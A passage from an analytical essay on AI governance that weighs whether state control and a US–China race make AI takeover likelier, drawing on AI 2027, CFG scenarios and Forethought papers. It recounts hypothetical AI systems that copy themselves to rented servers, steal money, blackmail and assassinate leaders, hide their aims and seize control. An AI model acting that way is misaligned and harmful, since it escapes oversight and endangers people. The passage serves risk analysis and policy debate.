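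The author expects close competition to make labs skimp on safety, but also to put powerful AI in public view sooner and produce a wider variety of AIs. Whether variety helps depends on how much harm one misaligned AI can do. If each of three labs had an independent 30% chance of building a misaligned AI, at least one would do so 66% of the time, but all three would do so less than 3% of the time. Three labs would be more dangerous than one if a single misaligned AI could take over, and much safer if a single aligned AI could prevent that. Real labs use similar methods, so they would probably tend to fail together, and their number would matter less than these figures suggest.

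*The future of AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, varies the politics more widely, with five scenarios that each have two endings. Its "Arms race" scenario assumes both state control and a US–China race. The US president starts a secret "AI Manhattan Project" with the three leading labs, and only about 200 people know of it. China merges its own labs, steals American models and then proposes a pause, which Washington refuses because nobody could verify it. Yet neither ending is an AI takeover. In one, automated weapons help turn a Chinese invasion of Taiwan into a much larger war. In the other, a nuclear standoff leads to an uneasy truce with inspectors in the datacenters.

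The takeover happens in the "Take-off" scenario, where Washington and Beijing support private companies and avoid "cumbersome state-run projects". American officials join company boards and the NSA vets staff, but the companies set the pace and do little safety testing. By 2030, AI systems run whole organizations. In one ending, these systems use drones to assassinate dozens of political and business leaders in 2032, blackmail others and build a joint successor that takes control. Militaries play almost no part in the takeover.

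In "Diplomacy", an AI copies itself to rented servers and steals about $140,000, which frightens governments into cooperating. In "Plateau" and "Big AI", AI never becomes able to do research without people, and there is no takeover, whatever governments do.

These endings shouldn't be counted as results. CFG chose its scenarios partly for variety, and "Arms race" ends by late 2029, when war or a truce has interrupted the work, so a takeover could still follow. "Take-off" isn't independent support for *AI 2027*, because Kokotajlo and Lifland gave CFG advice or feedback. But the scenarios make it easier to see which assumptions the takeovers depend on. All the takeovers involve AI that improves itself faster than people can follow, while the government's role varies from manager to customer to mere supporter.

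### Whether state control makes a takeover less likely

The simplest argument for state control is that one authority can stop everyone. Suppose three labs see the same ambiguous warning, and each has a 70% chance of stopping. If they decide independently, all three will stop only 34% of the time. A single, equally cautious authority would stop all the work 70% of the time.

A government could go further and merge the labs. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines what would follow. A merged project would have more chips than any one lab, so it might gain a longer lead over China and have more time to pause. It would also have fewer systems to protect and more government help in protecting them.

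They are not convinced that either benefit would last. China might merge its own labs and speed up, or blockade Taiwan to cut off American chips. It would also have more reason to attack a single project, and might do so earlier. Like Aschenbrenner's critics, they doubt that officials who had justified the project as necessary to beat China would slow down once they were ahead.

Forethought concludes that nobody should be confident that a merger would be good. Its best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, mainly because a small group could use the project to seize power. It also doubts that a merger would significantly reduce the risk of an AI takeover. The two researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which is lower than many of their colleagues' estimates. Someone who put that chance at 40% could accept their analysis and still favor a merger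 that made AI even slightly safer.

They also treat bureaucracy as a drawback, because it would slow the American project and shrink its lead. But a slower project would have more time to study its models, and Chinese labs might slow down too if they mainly follow American ones. So whether state control helps depends partly on what China is doing.

State control could also make problems harder to notice. If three independent teams each had a 40% chance of spotting a misaligned model, at least one of them would do so 78% of the time. A merger would leave fewer experts outside the project with the skill and motive to expose its mistakes. Secrecy would also discourage leaks, because someone who leaks from a classified project may go to prison rather than just lose a job. In *AI 2027*, Congress learns about Agent-4 through a leak. In one ending of "Diplomacy", the US and China stop companies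 from releasing their best models. This leaves many outside researchers able to test their ideas only on weaker models, which may not be able to hide their aims.

A government that depends on one lab may also protect it. In the story, OpenBrain's American competitors ask in July 2027 for rules that would slow it down, but they fail because OpenBrain has the president's support. The rules might have helped, even though the competitors' motive is selfish. The military also has a reason to resist delay, because it will fear fighting an enemy with better AI.

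State control also affects how rivals react. Karl Mueller, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that peace depends on what leaders believe AI can do. Even if no AI could destroy a country's nuclear weapons in a first strike, fear of such an AI could lead that country to attack. A secret military project would probably frighten Beijing more than a commercial AI company would. In the same collection, Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous time is the long period when nobody knows how far the others have got, so moving quickly and openly may be safer than moving slowly. Her argument is reasonable for war but much weaker for AI takeover, because people who move quickly have less time to check their models.

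Sharing control among several countries might preserve the power to stop the AI without leaving that power to one president. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* describes a plan in which the United States would hold 52% of the votes, but the leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that shut down the datacenters. A president who wanted to keep winning the race could not then decide alone to keep the AI running. The author suspects that Washington would not accept the switches. He has also become less sure that the project is a good idea, partly because he now thinks ordinary commercial incentives are more likely to lead companies to solve alignment.

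The safest form of state control is probably one that lets the government stop any lab but keeps the labs separate. Forethought suggests a version in which labs would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. Keeping the labs separate would preserve several groups of experts who can check each other's work. But the approval requirement would make a takeover less likely only if the officials in charge feared a misaligned model more than falling behind.

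### How much the two assumptions add to the risk

Some invented numbers give a sense of scale. If the risk of AI takeover is 20% when governments direct a race and 10% when they don't, and the chance of such a race is 60%, the total risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 10%, or 16%. Cutting the chance of a race to 30% lowers the total to 13%, and ruling out the race lowers it to 10%.

The benefit depends on the gap between the two risks, as the table shows.

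| Assumption | Takeover risk with a state-directed race | Takeover risk without one | Total if the race is 60% likely | Total if it is 30% likely |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The race doubles the risk | 20% | 10% | 16% | 13% |
| Commercial rivalry is almost as dangerous | 20% | 17% | 18.8% | 17.9% |
| State direction makes AI safer overall | 10% | 20% | 14% | 17% |

The step-by-step test makes the second row more plausible than it might seem, because a close commercial rival could prompt the decision to keep using Agent-4. The third row is roughly what Aschenbrenner hopes for, and it requires a government that actually uses its lead for safety.

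Better alignment methods could matter more than either assumption. If they halved the risk in both cases of the first row, the total would fall from 16% to 8%, lower than it would be without a race. But a race would make those methods harder to develop, because researchers would have less time and perhaps less computing power. The calculation also combines state direction and racing, although either can occur without the other. If Washington and Beijing both used their power to slow every lab in their own countries, the risk could fall below the 10% in the first row.
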